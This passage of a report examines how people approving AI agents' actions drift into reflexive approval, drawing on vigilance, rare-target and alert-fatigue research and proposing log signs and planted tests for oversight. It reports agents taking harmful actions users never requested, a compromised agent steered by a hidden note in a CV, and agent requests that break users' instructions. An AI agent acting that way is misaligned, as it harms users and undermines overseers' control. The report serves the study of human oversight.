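A survey gives some support to the idea that people treat approval prompts differently from other work they review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, and often approving just one type of action this way was enough to be counted in the 61%. Still, the results suggest that reflexive approval isn't confined to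 careless people.

The comparison of actual harm is the most relevant to safety. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how severe the harm was. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

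In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action at severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure for sessions with the automated check was 2.4%. The gap appeared at every severity level the company tested.

These percentages don't show that manual approval caused more harm. Users chose their own mode, and those who switched to the automated check may have had better backups, different projects or more experience. In the manual-mode sessions, a standing allow-rule may also have let some actions through without a prompt, in which case no reviewer failed to catch them.

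The rates are also hard to compare because they cover only the sessions that the pipeline flagged. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each mode contain serious harm. If the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates are 63 ÷ 1,000 = 6.3% and 63 ÷ 2,625 = 2.4%. The published gap would then come entirely from more frequent flagging of harmless automated sessions. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers can't rule it out because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. It also doesn't say whether the grading model could tell which mode a session had used.

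The company says that the automated check lets tasks run longer without interruption, so the sessions with the check were probably longer. Longer sessions give an agent more opportunities to do harm. If the sessions with the check were indeed longer, their lower rate is stronger evidence for the company's conclusion.

Anthropic published these results to justify making automated review the default, and it chose which analyses to report. Even so, the trial's central result is hard to dismiss, because most testers approved a clearly dangerous command and a difference of 800 to 6 is far too large to be chance. A click on an approval prompt is therefore poor evidence that somebody examined the request. It is still unknown how much better or worse reviewers do in other jobs, or how manual approval affects real harm. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review the agent's high-stakes changes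 to production infrastructure.

### What other researchers have found

Responding to the results a day later, the software developer Simon Willison accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but pointed out that the automated check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks that hide instructions in what an agent reads.

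An independent experiment produced a much higher catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of these. They allowed 94.1% of the actions that the task required, so their false alarm rate was about 6%. They spent an average of 142 seconds in total on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

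Participants did better in those eight seconds than one might expect, but they had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. More than a third of the requests were bad. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants made only 18 decisions and had no code to write during the session. Beforehand, they had also judged examples of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which may have alerted them to which kinds of action mattered.

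The studies also defined a bad request differently. Yan counted any action outside the assigned task, even if it did no damage. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants approved. Without that action, the catch rate rises to 68%. The experiment shows that people can catch a majority of unwanted actions under favourable conditions, though it can't show which of those conditions made the difference. Because of the differences between the studies, it isn't a failed replication of the trial.

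*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic tasks. Each of its 303 participants completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with a secretly compromised agent. In one task, a hidden note in a CV made the agent favour that candidate. Afterwards, participants answered a neutral question about whether they had noticed anything unusual. With only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% had noticed something, even though the researchers counted "unsure" as a yes. The rate rose to 20.0% when a reminder accompanied every response from the agent, and to 25.0% when an alert interrupted the work after suspicious output.

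These rates measure only whether people noticed something, and a person who becomes suspicious may still carry on. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes for the three kinds of warning, so differences between the warnings should be treated with caution. Technical expertise didn't appear to help. Among participants who saw the disclaimer, 6.8% of those with advanced technical skills noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others, a gap that may be due to chance. Knowing that a task was risky didn't appear to help either. Participants rated a medical task as the most dangerous of the nine, but they noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

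Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have caught a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 programmers, who often missed silent defects in an agent's code while feeling sure of their judgement.

### Losing vigilance over time

Psychologists have long studied why people miss more as a task goes on. Norman Mackworth studied this for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long a radar operator could watch for submarines. *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, published in 1948, describes his experiment, in which people watched a pointer on a blank dial for two hours. The pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half hour it jumped two steps, and the observer had to report the jump.

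Observers missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. Most of it happened between the first and second half hours, which is the reason for the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited.

Such a decline can occur because observers become worse at telling a signal from background events, or because they become more reluctant to report one. In the 1979 paper *Memory load and event rate control sensitivity decrements in sustained attention*, Raja Parasuraman found that observers' ability to detect signals declined when events came quickly and each one had to be compared with a standard held in memory. It declined much less when either condition was missing.

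Only part of the vigilance research applies to an approval gate, because each request waits for an answer, requests arrive far more slowly than one a second, and a reviewer usually has other things to do between them. The finding about memory may apply better. A clerk who closes an invoice before looking at the payment has to remember the account number, unless the screen shows both account numbers. But the research gives little reason to expect a drop from 17% to 5% merely because time has passed.

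### Missing what is rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in a short task. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Their participants looked for tools in pictures of overlapping objects that roughly imitated baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

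When targets are rare, people give up the search sooner, because stopping early is nearly always the right decision. They also demand stronger evidence before they say a target is present.

A third possible cause, especially relevant to an "approve" button, is that people respond too quickly. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff repeated the experiment in 2007 but let participants correct their previous answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Participants had often seen the target but had already pressed the usual key. The title of their paper, *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, overstates the case somewhat, because Wolfe's group later used harder pictures and found that people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves. Both results can be true because some misses are slips that the person recognises at once, while others come from too short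 a search. An undo button only helps with the slips.

The effect occurs among professionals too. For a 2013 paper, *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital screening service's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed only those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%. The researchers warn against relying heavily on one study. The readers in the later session also knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more careful.

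The prevalence effect fits an approval gate better than the vigilance decrement does, because bad requests are usually rare. It may also help explain why the testers got worse within a session. A tester who has no idea how common dangerous commands are learns from the harmless ones. A simple rule from Laplace, the French mathematician, estimates the chance that the next item is bad, after n harmless items in a row, as:

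1 ÷ (n + 2)

This gives 14% after 5 harmless prompts and 2% after 50. Someone who updates their expectations in roughly this way has less reason to look closely with each harmless prompt, even if they aren't tired. Nobody asked the testers what they expected, so this explanation is a conjecture.

Some evidence also suggests that the prevalence effect found with pictures doesn't simply carry over to prompts. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model handled the actions it classified as safe and passed the other 10 to the user. Those 10 included all seven unwanted actions, which therefore made up 70% of the prompts instead of 39%. The prevalence effect predicts a higher catch rate, but the 44 participants in this group blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, a slightly smaller share than the people who had reviewed everything. The difference may be due to chance, and bad requests weren't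 rare in either group. Rarity may also matter less when the hard part is judging whether an action is acceptable rather than spotting an object.

### Seeing the same alert again

Hospital software warns doctors when, for example, a new prescription may react badly with another drug. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Hospitals call this alert fatigue, a term that covers two explanations. Clinicians may have too much to process at once, or they may get used to the alerts.

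Jessica Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They analysed the drug alerts and reminders about recommended care that 112 primary care clinicians received from January 2010 to June 2013. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year.

The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder dropped by 30% for each additional reminder in the same visit. If that figure holds for every extra reminder, three more would cut acceptance to about a third (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Acceptance also dropped by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients and visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference. Clinicians also did not gradually stop responding to newly introduced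 reminders, as they would if they were becoming habituated.

This research resembles agent review more closely than the laboratory work does, because the clinicians were doing their real jobs, the prompts interrupted other work, and a wrong answer could hurt somebody. It suggests that ten prompts within one task may do more damage than ten spread over a day, and that repeated prompts about the same thing are particularly harmful. For example, when a coding agent asks permission to run the same test command eight times, its user comes to expect the same request in the ninth prompt.

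Drug alerts are only partly comparable to permission prompts. A drug alert appears because software has detected a possible problem, while most permission prompts appear because an action belongs to a category that needs approval. Ancker and colleagues also measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, not whether they were right to. Many dismissed alerts were probably irrelevant, so a lower acceptance rate need not mean worse decisions. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways, such as involving sicker patients with more urgent problems.

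The finding on newly introduced reminders also seems to conflict with the research by Vance and colleagues, in which people's adherence to permission warnings fell over three weeks. The results may differ because software warnings look nearly identical every time, whereas each medical reminder concerns a particular patient. If so, an agent's permission prompts are more like the software warnings, and both the number of prompts in a task and the weeks of exposure may matter.

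### Why the rate starts so low

The studies with known targets all found a decline, but from very different starting points.

| Study | Catch rate in the easier condition | Catch rate in the harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mackworth | 84% (first half hour) | 72% (last half hour) |
| Wolfe and colleagues | 93% (target in half of the pictures) | 70% (target in 1%) |
| Evans and colleagues | 88% (cancer in half of the cases) | 70% (ordinary screening) |
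| Anthropic | About 17% (early in a session) | About 5% (after 50 or more prompts) |

Even under the worse conditions, people in the older studies caught at least 70% of the targets. Time and rarity may explain part of the testers' decline, but they can't explain why the testers caught just 17% at the start. People in the older studies only had to look for the target, while a programmer answering a permission prompt is trying to get something else done.

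Many users also decide that most prompts don't deserve close attention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people examined an agent's work depended on their trust in the agent, the task's importance, time pressure and the action's consequences. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

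Skimming prompts can be sensible on average. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading a prompt properly takes 30 seconds. A programmer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 50 minutes a day reading and would meet one dangerous command every ten working days, which comes to more than eight hours of reading per dangerous command. Skimming saves time if the worst likely outcome is an hour spent restoring files, but eight hours of reading is worthwhile if it prevents the loss of a customer database. The programmer often can't tell which of these is at stake without reading the prompt.

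The reading time per bad request is very different at the payments company, where a re-review suggested that about 43 of the 1,000 weekly requests are bad. At the same 30 seconds per request, reviewers would spend under 12 minutes reading for each bad one.

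## Which signs in the log suggest that approval has become a reflex?

A manager at the payments company can search the existing log today for behaviour that would be odd in a clerk who reads the requests, such as approving a three-page invoice one second after opening it. Re-reviewing approvals takes a senior colleague's time, and a manager needs months of planted tests to learn much about one clerk. Hsu and colleagues want evidence like that in the log, including how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject, before anyone accepts a claim that people control a financial agent. They argue that if the approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings suggest.

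Many teams couldn't produce such figures. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 41 of 203 developers reported logging or auditing their agents' actions.

| Sign | How to compute it | What suggests a reflex | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approvals by people ÷ requests that people answered | Close to 100%, or rising | The agent makes few mistakes |
| Active review time | Time of answer − time of opening, less any time spent in other windows | Too short to read the request | The reviewer already knows the case, or the screen is very clear |
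| Growth with complexity | Median active time for complex requests ÷ median for simple ones | A ratio near 1 | The extra length is routine, such as 40 similar invoice lines |
| Edits and rejections | Each ÷ requests that people answered | Falling towards zero | Fewer errors, or reviewers correct the agent elsewhere |
| Evidence opened | Requests where the reviewer opened the relevant document ÷ requests that had one | Rarely opened | The screen already shows what matters |
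| Comments | Comments, or words of comment, per review | Falling | Less to comment on |
| Runs of approvals | Longest series by one reviewer without an edit or rejection | Much longer than chance would produce | A batch of easy requests |

### Rising approval and fewer comments

The most direct evidence on how these signs change over time comes from code review. A coding agent can propose a change to a shared project by submitting a pull request, which somebody reviews before the change becomes part of the project. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into ten equal parts and pooled the results.

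| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment without a verdict (the remainder) | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments fell by 22%. That comparison uses the two ends of the range and gives more weight to people who reviewed a lot. Approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. Approval drifted upward, but even at the end reviewers approved fewer than half of the changes straight away, far below the 97% approval rate for permission prompts.

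Approval rates rose during 2025 for agents' code but not for people's, so general leniency among reviewers can't explain the rise. Something specific to agents' code, or to how people treated it, must have changed. For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of code that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 31% of agents' changes and 38% of people's. By June, approval of people's changes had dropped to 29%, and approval of agents' changes was about ten points higher.

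Better code from the agents would produce the same pattern. The four main agents in the study all received updates in 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality. They show that the typical size of agents' pull requests stayed flat, but a 50-line change can be good or bad. They also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date, and experience seemed to matter more. But the two rise together for any one person, and the typical reviewer supplied only 17 reviews, too few to separate them well. Approval of people's code also fell, and teams may have been handing routine work to agents and keeping the difficult changes for themselves. That would lower the approval rate for people's code and raise the rate for agents' code without any change in how carefully anyone read.

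A change in which pull requests reached reviewers could have had a similar effect. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate for people's code. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, the rate was 69% for agents' changes to tests but 25% for their bug fixes. If teams start sending reviewers the easy changes they used to merge unread, approval rises and comments fall even if reviewers are as careful as before. The two studies' periods only partly overlap, so this is only a possible explanation for what Yu and colleagues observed. Still, the drop in unreviewed merges counts against the idea that people are steadily ceasing to check agents' work.

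Yu and colleagues' main evidence for reflexive approval is that the reviewers whose approval rose most also cut back most on comments (a rank correlation of −0.56, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They argue that reviewers who had simply come to trust agents with good reason would approve more but inspect just as closely. But reviewers comment on what they think is worth mentioning, and they would find less to mention in code with fewer faults. An approval also probably needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so the average number of comments would fall as approvals rose even if every reviewer read each line as before. Counting comments only within approved changes would remove that second effect.

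Comments can decline without a loss of scrutiny, because some mainly tell the agent what to do. An agent that needs fewer instructions such as "now do the same for the login page" will receive fewer comments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) separates comments that steer the agent from other human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that comments on agents' pull requests declined in the third and fourth quarters of development, and suggests that familiarity had reduced the need for discussion. Agents' pull requests still drew more comments than people's.

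At the payments company, clerks rarely write anything when they approve, so the manager would learn very little from comments. If clerks had to comment, most would just write "OK".

### Edits, rejections and long runs

A rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own, but a manager can compare how the same people treat different kinds of request. Anthropic, for example, compared users' rejections of permission prompts with their rejections of plans.

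Reviewers who rarely object at the approval prompt may still be correcting the agent in other ways. Wu and colleagues cite usage records showing that experienced Claude Code users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. In a log that records only answers to prompts, these users would seem to have stopped paying attention.

Reviewers may also correct an action after approving it. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave 55 programming students a tool that suggested one line of code at a time. On average, a student pressed Tab to accept a line and left it alone 17 times, and accepted a line and immediately edited it about 18 times. Counting only Tab presses would have missed those edits. The payments company should likewise count it as a correction when a clerk approves a payment and cancels it a minute later.

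In hospitals, overriding an alert is the response that may signal a reflex. The review *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers to look at the reasons for overrides, response times and later harm together instead of relying on the override rate alone.

Yu and colleagues suggest a second look when one reviewer approves a long series of changes in a row. What counts as long depends on the approval rate. If a reviewer approves a share p of requests, and the ones to reject turn up at random, the average number of requests until the reviewer approves n in a row is:

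(1 ÷ pⁿ − 1) ÷ (1 − p)

At 97% approval, a run of 100 approvals in a row takes about 670 requests on average. If five careful clerks share the company's 1,000 weekly requests, one or two such runs will occur by chance every week. A run of 200 takes about 14,700 requests, so the team will produce one three or four times a year. A long run is much stronger evidence of reflexive approval in code review, where approval is much rarer. At 42% approval, a run of only ten would take about 10,000 reviews.

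Bad requests tend to arrive in clusters, so long runs of approvals are more common than the formula implies. A faulty update to the agent can cause fifty bad requests in one afternoon, followed by a month with none. The manager should also check what was in the run, since 200 approvals of the same monthly rent payments are weaker evidence of reflexive approval than 200 approvals of assorted invoices.

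### Queue time and active review time

Yu and colleagues found that the median time to a review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. One might expect that time to fall if reviewers had begun to approve by reflex.

That clock starts when the agent opens the pull request and stops when the reviewer submits the review. Most of the 13 hours must be waiting, while the reviewer sleeps, attends meetings or works through other requests. Yu and colleagues conclude that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time actively inspecting. Their data show only that the total time increased. They inferred the shorter inspection from the comments, because the dataset doesn't record when anyone opened a change to read it.

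The Harlow payment shows that time in the queue can hide reading time. The clerk read for 19 seconds, which was 0.3% of the time between the request's arrival and the answer. Reading for ten times as long would have added less than three minutes, which nobody would notice in a queue that varies by hours.

Time to merge has the same problem. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* both report that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's. Careless review could explain this, but so could easier changes, or a developer who asked the agent for the change and is waiting for it.

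The time from opening a request to answering it can mislead too. A clerk who opens twenty requests in separate tabs before lunch and approves them all afterwards appears to have studied each one for an hour. Subtracting the time when another tab or window was in front removes most of that error.

### Answers too fast for reading

A very short review time is easier to interpret than a long one. The text on the Harlow screen has 16 words, which take about four seconds to read at an ordinary speed. A clerk who approves the action after one second hasn't read the text, unless the queue had already displayed the same text. A clerk who takes a minute may have been reading or doing something else, such as answering the phone.

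Web browsers have collected the best field data on fast answers. In April and May 2013, Google Chrome recorded how users who had agreed to share data responded to warnings about a website's security certificate, the file that proves the site's identity. The timer started only when the warning came to the front, so it roughly measured active review time. Of the users who clicked through to the site, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, long enough to read about six words. Of those who heeded the warning, 47% left within 3.5 seconds.

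Users clicked through the most common warning faster and at a higher rate than any other. It concerned certificates from an issuer that the browser didn't recognise, and users ignored 82% of these warnings, compared with 57% of those about expired certificates. We would expect this if people get used to what they see most. Users also rarely looked for more information, clicking a button labelled "Help me understand" in only 1.6% of cases.

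Chrome users often had a good reason to dismiss a warning quickly. Many certificate warnings come from honest websites with a mistake in their settings, and Chrome didn't remember exceptions at the time, so people who used such a site daily had to dismiss the same warning each time. When the warning was about malicious software or a password-stealing site, fewer than a quarter of Chrome users went ahead. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, later asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users for their reasons just after they responded to a real warning. They gave many reasons, which depended on the situation, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. Similarly, a clerk at the payments company may correctly recognise a landlord's rent payment at a glance because it is the same every month.

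To check whether active time grows with complexity, the manager can sort one clerk's requests by the number of documents or invoice lines and compare the median times for the simplest and most complex thirds. If the median is five seconds for both, the clerk's answers probably don't depend much on what the requests contain.

Better displays can also shorten review. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Some of the violations were hard to recognise from the request alone. In one, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file that it had earlier filled with data the user had told it not to share. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

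| Display | Median time | Bad requests approved | Acceptable requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 16.3 s | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| Description and exact details of the action | 23.4 s | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Details, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 38.6 s | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 33.2 s | 24.2% | 85.8% |

From the first display to the third, people took longer and approved fewer bad requests, as expected with more to read. With the last display, they were faster than with the log and approved even fewer bad requests. After statistical adjustment, that improvement was 7.9 percentage points, but the range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it may not be real. There is no sign that the quicker reviewers did worse. A company that introduced such a screen would see active time drop by 14% and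 might wrongly conclude that its clerks had stopped reading.

Hutchison and colleagues could compare waiting time with actual errors because their tool sometimes suggested a deliberately wrong line. Students who waited longer before acting accepted somewhat fewer wrong lines, but the correlation was only −0.26, which is borderline for statistical significance with 55 people. The share of all suggestions that a student accepted with the Tab key was much more strongly correlated with accepting wrong lines, at 0.73. This is partly because the wrong lines count towards both figures, and a student who accepts nearly everything will accept nearly every error.

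### What separated catches from misses

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded 36 programmers in far more detail than a company would, using glasses that tracked their gaze, a watch that measured their pulse, and software that logged their typing, cursor movements and tests. Each participant completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the tests supplied with the task in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a defect they missed. For example, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

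Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. Their confidence was almost useless as a sign of whether they had missed one. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's usual rating. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point higher on the one they caught.

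Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect and testing the repair. A reviewer at an approval gate can reject a request in one click, so the difference there would probably be smaller.

The comparison also works only between similar tasks. Participants caught the billing defect in 9 of 12 attempts and spent an average of 6.1 minutes on that task. They spent 8.7 minutes on a task about overlapping class times but caught its defect in only 1 of 12 attempts. A manager who ranked requests by review time would have concluded that the second task was reviewed better.

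Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they resolved a defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%). Typing speed and cursor distance made no difference. Clerks hardly type when they approve payments, so this measure won't transfer to them. But the result is a reason to distrust software that scores attention by counting clicks and scrolling, because someone who stops to think will score badly.

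Eye movements, heart rate and breathing didn't reliably distinguish catches from misses. Across all participants, eye movements seemed to differ, but when the researchers compared the same person's catch and miss, the differences disappeared or, for one measure, reversed. The watch's readings of heart rate and breathing fell as people settled in and had no dependable link to the outcome. However, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, followed people's responses to repeated warnings over five days and judged eye tracking a valid measure of habituation. Noticing that someone looks less at a familiar warning is simpler than telling whether they have understood a piece of code, so a company would learn little from tracking its clerks' eyes.

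Recent events also seemed to matter. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a visible failure makes people suspicious and that a single success ends the suspicion. The evidence is weak, though, because the second group had only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty. Across all tasks, participants caught about as many silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). Still, clerks may be at their most careful in the week after a fraud alert, so a manager who looks at review times from that week should compare them with those from a quieter one.

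### Opening the evidence

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants in the same study went beyond the compulsory test, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to check it. A company that counted any such activity as review would report a review rate of 92%, but participants caught 39% of the defects.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced where the rest went wrong. In 40 tasks, participants examined something related to the requirements, and in 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Exposing the billing defect, for instance, meant entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the total came to zero. In 5 of those 35 tasks, participants had the revealing result in front of them but didn't realise what it meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30, fixed it in 26, and resolved it in other ways in two.

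So it matters which evidence a reviewer opens. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, less often approved destructive commands, changes to live systems and two other sensitive kinds of action without close review, but developers who consulted documentation more often let an agent read secret files without close review. The survey can't show that either habit caused these differences, but it suggests that different ways of looking something up don't all protect against careless approval.

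At the payments company, the clerk who approved the Harlow payment had opened the invoice. For this kind of fraud, the useful figure is how often clerks open the supplier file when a payment's account number has changed. If they never do, and the screen doesn't show the old number, they can catch the change only by luck or memory. A low figure for all requests is less worrying, because clerks may sensibly open the file only when something looks wrong. If the company redesigns the screen to show both numbers, clerks will open the file less often but catch more changed accounts.

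### Which signs are worth logging

The two most useful signs are active review time and whether the reviewer opened the document that mattered, because either can show that a proper check didn't happen. If a reviewer approves a payment after one second with the supplier file closed, they can't have compared the account numbers. A record as full as Harlow's already includes the times and the opened documents, so the software only has to add when the request's window was in front. It also helps to record edits, rejections and later cancellations, with the reasons for them. The type and size of each request are essential because a fair comparison is between a clerk's figures and the same clerk's earlier figures for similar requests.

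Approval rates and runs of consecutive approvals are easy to compute from the same log, but they are weak evidence of reflexive approval where nearly every request is acceptable. Comments are useful only where reviewers already write them. Confidence ratings, gaze and pulse aren't worth collecting for this purpose.

None of these signs can prove that a reviewer caught a bad request, because they describe what the reviewer did and not whether anything was wrong with the request. Clerk C-07 had the Harlow request open for long enough to read the screen four times and looked at the invoice, but the payment still went to a fraudster. Another clerk might correctly reject a payment to an unknown supplier in two seconds, or read a request carefully for ten minutes and reject it when nothing was wrong.

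The signs can still help a manager choose which approvals a senior colleague should recheck, provided that clerks have no reason to manipulate the signs. The approvals chosen this way have to stay separate from the random sample the company uses to estimate its catch rate.

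## How can worse review be told apart from a better agent?

Most signs of reflexive approval also appear in the log when an agent improves, because its reviewers have less to object to. If the approval rate climbs from 90% to 97%, the agent may have improved, review may have worsened, or both. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers disagree with an agent less often over time, since this could be a sign of growing acquiescence. But disagreement should also fall as an agent improves, so a manager needs a second measure that doesn't depend on how good the agent is.

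### Two offices with the same approval rate

Suppose the payments company runs its agent in two more offices, Denver and Tampa, each with its own clerks. Over a year, the approval rate rises from 90% to 97% in both. Each office gets 40 planted tests a quarter, of constant difficulty. At the start, clerks in each office stop 32 of the 40. A year later, Denver's clerks stop 31 and Tampa's stop 18.

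With a catch rate from the tests, the manager can rearrange the earlier equation for the rejection rate to estimate how many requests are bad:

Share of requests that are bad = (rejection rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

The table assumes that the false alarm rate is 1% throughout and that the planted tests are as hard to catch as the agent's real mistakes.

| | Both offices, a year ago | Denver now | Tampa now |
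|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Planted tests caught | 32 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Estimated bad requests per 1,000 | 114 | 26 | 45 |
| Estimated misses per 1,000 | 23 | 6 | 25 |

In Denver, bad requests have fallen by more than three quarters, and far fewer get past the clerks. Worse review alone would have raised Tampa's approval rate only to 94%, so its agent has improved too. But Tampa's clerks now miss more than half of the bad requests, so about as many bad payments go out as a year ago. If the clerks no longer read the requests, they have probably stopped raising false alarms too, in which case the estimate rises to 67 bad requests, 37 of them missed.

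The agent's improvement may even have made review worse, because bad requests have become rarer in Tampa and people tend to miss things they rarely see.

### When the remaining mistakes are harder to catch

As the agent improves, it becomes less safe to assume that test mistakes are as hard to catch as real ones. Suppose that of every 100 bad requests, 70 are obvious, such as an invoice paid twice, and 30 are subtle, such as a changed account number. The clerks catch 95% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones, for a total of 80. Then an update stops the agent from making the obvious mistakes. The clerks' catch rate on real requests drops from 80% to 45%, although they work as they did before.

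A re-review of real decisions would show that drop, and the manager might blame the clerks for it. Planted tests with the old mix of obvious and subtle errors would still give 80%. The company needs both figures, because the 80% shows that the clerks are as careful as ever and the 45% shows that the gate now stops fewer than half of the agent's actual mistakes. The company can keep one set of tests at the same difficulty, build another from the agent's latest errors, and report the two results separately.

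Holding test difficulty constant takes some care. In the covert tests that Buser and colleagues analysed, screeners' odds of finding the item in the hardest tests were about one-eighth of their odds in the easiest. The airport's staff reassessed each test's difficulty after they knew the result, which may exaggerate the gap. Even so, slightly harder tests could easily be mistaken for a decline in the reviewers' performance.

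### What reviewers' comments can't settle

The research on rising approval in code review has no such second measure. Yu and colleagues list three explanations that fit their data: justified trust in the agents, a growing backlog, and reflexive approval. They favour reflex, but argue that the practical outcome is the same for all three, because approval rises while scrutiny falls. That seems wrong if the outcome that matters is how many bad changes get through. Denver and Tampa have the same approval rate, yet Tampa lets through about four times as many bad payments. Showing reviewers their approval trend next to later defects, as the researchers suggest, would help to separate the explanations.

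Closer study of the comments has not settled the question either. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) analysed the wording of 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers. The variety of vocabulary and the amount of technical detail showed no steady decline, though one might expect comments to become vaguer or more repetitive if people had stopped reading the code. The share of comments containing a question or a request for a change was 73% in the earliest tenth and 71% in the latest.

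Reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones. Using a language model's measurements of the comments, a classifier identified whether a group of them came from the earlier or later half of a reviewer's history with 66% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing "later". The difference may have little to do with attention, because comments written around the same time often concern the same part of a project, and a reviewer who moves on to other work will write about different things. Approval also tended to change before the technical detail in comments did, so the wording would be a poor early warning.

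### A control chart for the catch rate

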